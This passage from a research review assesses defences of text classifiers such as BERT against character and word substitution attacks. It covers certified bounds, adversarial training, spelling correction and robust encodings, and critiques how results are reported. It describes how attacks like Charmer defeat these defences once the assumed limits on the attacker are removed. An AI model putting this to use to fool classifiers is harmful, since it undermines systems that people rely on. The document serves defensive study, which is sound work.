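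Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

where M_ij is an upper limit on the slope of F_i in the direction of input number j, and T_ijk is an upper limit on its curvature when inputs j and k change together.

In an invented example, a substitution changes two inputs by 0.1 and 0.2. If the slope limits are 2 and 1, the slope term is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the curvature limits are 1 and 2 for the inputs separately and 0.5 for the pair, the curvature term is 0.055. An output with these limits can change by at most the sum of the two terms, 0.455. If the correct class leads every other class by more than twice that amount, the substitution can't change the label.

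S-GBT adds the slope and curvature limits to the training loss as penalties, so the network learns to respond more smoothly. In a convolutional network, each curvature limit is the product of the largest filter weights for the two inputs, multiplied by 0.77, the greatest curvature of the tanh function.

This formula can't give the tighter guarantee that Bouri and colleagues claim for the second-order method. M already limits the slope everywhere between the original and altered vectors, so the slope term alone is a valid bound, and adding a positive curvature term only loosens it. Penalising curvature may still make a network harder to fool, but researchers would have to attack the network to test this.

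The table shows results for a convolutional network that sorts Yahoo questions into ten topics. Interval bounds are an older certified method that passes ranges of possible inputs through the network.

| Defence | Unaltered text | PWWS | Genetic attack | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Interval bounds | 63.1% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| Slope penalty only | 72.8% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
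| S-GBT | 63.3% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 90.7% |

S-GBT appears more accurate under attack than on unaltered text because its attack figures cover 1,000 questions that the network first answered correctly. The paper describes the same procedure for every defence. But the older defences always score lower under attack than on unaltered text, on both collections and both kinds of network, as one would expect if their figures were percentages of all test texts.

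If so, S-GBT's 88.6% under PWWS would be 56.1% of all texts (0.633 × 0.886), below the 66.2% for the slope penalty alone. The reported lead of more than 20 points could then come entirely from the choice of denominator.

These figures measure how often three attacks failed. They are also not guarantees, although the paper calls them "certified robust accuracy", because another attack might succeed on the same texts. For the recurrent network, Bouri and colleagues compute the limits only for the last step in each direction, so the limits don't cover the network's processing of the whole text.

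Bouri and colleagues derive bounds for recurrent and convolutional networks but not for transformers. Their method covers substitutions that keep the number of words the same, which excludes deletions and insertions, and they don't test character edits. It also depends on a list of permitted substitutes, which they describe as up to eight close neighbours in GloVe. Since GloVe places many words with opposite meanings close together, a guarantee over such a list could require the classifier to keep its prediction when a substitution changes the correct label.

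### Does training against one attack protect against another?

Adversarial training trains a classifier on altered texts. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it to test whether character and word attacks exploit the same weakness. They trained BERT on SST-2 with either Charmer's single-character edits or TextGrad's word edits. The training loss, TRADES, penalises differences between the classifier's predictions for the original and altered versions of a text.

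They measured character-level attack success with Charmer, again limited to one edit, and word-level attack success with TextFooler. The figures for the two adversarially trained versions are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Character-level success | Word-level success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
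| With TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Each kind of training helped against its own kind of attack but not the other. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, at least some of the protection should have carried over.

The result for Charmer training is weaker evidence than it looks. TextFooler can change any number of words and succeeds almost every time, so a small improvement in robustness might only force it to change more words, without lowering its success rate. The result for TextGrad training doesn't have this problem, because a success rate of 64.0% left plenty of room for a decrease.

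Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that TextGrad training makes BERT more vulnerable to typos. The increase of 3.3 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (4.9 points), so the final figures don't establish the claim. The training curves give it some support, since accuracy under character attack rose for about 400 steps and then began to fall.

BERT thus seems to have at least two weaknesses that need separate defences. This fits how the two kinds of edit change the classifier's input. A typo usually replaces a word's familiar subword with several that carry little of its meaning, while a word swap often introduces a familiar word with misleading associations. Learning to handle one doesn't obviously help the classifier handle the other. However, the experiment covers only one model and one collection of short reviews.

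### Robustness to changes that should matter

TextGrad training also raised BERT's error rate on unaltered text from 7.6% to 19.1%. This may be partly because many of the attacks are invalid. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, TextGrad's developers reported that 56.5% of its attacks change the meaning of the sentence. Training a classifier to give these altered sentences their original labels teaches it to ignore differences that may matter.

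This would also affect how to interpret the fall in TextFooler's success rate from 95.2% to 71.4%. Some of TextFooler's edits change the correct label, and a classifier that keeps its original prediction after such an edit counts as robust even though it is now wrong. Nobody separated valid from invalid edits in this test, so the real improvement is uncertain.

Invalid edits can't explain every failure, because the stricter TextFooler still fooled BERT on some texts with changes as harmless as "film" to "films". Invalid edits probably account for a larger share of successful word-level attacks than of successful character-level ones, since one typo usually leaves the rest of a sentence intact.

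Charmer training raised errors on unaltered text by less, from 7.6% to 12.8%. Part of both increases may come from the training schedule, because the ordinary classifier appears to be the ready-made one from TextAttack, whereas the other versions had a single pass through the training data.

### Spelling correction

If broken subwords cause the failures on misspelt text, correcting the spelling before tokenisation should prevent many of those failures. Pruthi and colleagues tested this in 2019 by placing a word recogniser in front of BERT. For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter and the unordered letters in between, and uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word. They trained it on random typos and added ways to handle rare and unknown words, which cut its error rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about a third.

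The recogniser raised BERT's accuracy under a one-typo attack from 45.8% to 75%, recovering about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack. This result supports the subword explanation. The recogniser also outperformed adversarial training and ordinary spell checkers in the same study.

Pruthi and colleagues found that the most accurate recogniser wasn't always the best defence, because robustness also depends on what they call sensitivity, roughly the number of different outputs a recogniser produces for misspellings of the same word. For example, if one recogniser turns ten typos of "superb" into "superb" eight times, "suburb" once and "super" once, while another produces "superb" seven times and a neutral word three times, the first makes fewer mistakes but gives an attacker two wrong words to choose from instead of one.

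### Robust encodings and the limits they assume

The defence in *Robust Encodings* (Jones et al., 2020) takes the idea of low sensitivity further by grouping words that typos could turn into one another and giving the classifier the group instead of the exact word. A typo that stays within the group leaves the classifier's input unchanged. But different words can end up in the same group, so the classifier loses information even when the spelling is correct.

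Both defences assume that typos change each word at most once, use only lowercase letters, and leave short words and the first and last letters of longer words unchanged. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer on SST-2 with and without these restrictions.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered text | Success with restrictions | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Spelling correction | 88.5% | 70.3% | 100% |
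| Robust encodings | 83.9% | 1.0% | 100% |

Within the assumed limits, robust encodings stopped almost every attack, while spelling correction stopped about three in ten. Spelling correction did much worse than in 2019, probably because Charmer could make several edits to a text instead of one. Without the limits, neither defence stopped any attack. Charmer needed slightly fewer edits on average against the spelling corrector (1.3) than against BERT alone (1.5).

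A defence can appear almost perfect because of a single assumption about the attacker. Removing the restriction on short words or the one on repeated edits made little difference, but removing any one of the other three raised the attack's success rate to at least 93.9% against spelling correction and 71.7% against robust encodings.

The rules about first and last letters help keep every word readable, but a reader can usually judge a review even if some words are unreadable. An edit that breaks the rules may make one word unclear but leave the right label obvious, so it can be a valid attack that these defences were not designed to handle.

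This also weakens a common reason for ignoring character attacks. Zhu and colleagues left them out of the RTD-Guard tests partly because spell checkers often filter them easily. That is true of ordinary typos but not of the ones Charmer found. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training a more promising defence, but their evidence is still limited. The 20.3% success rate against the adversarially trained classifier was measured with only one edit allowed per text, while Charmer's standard limit on SST-2 is ten.
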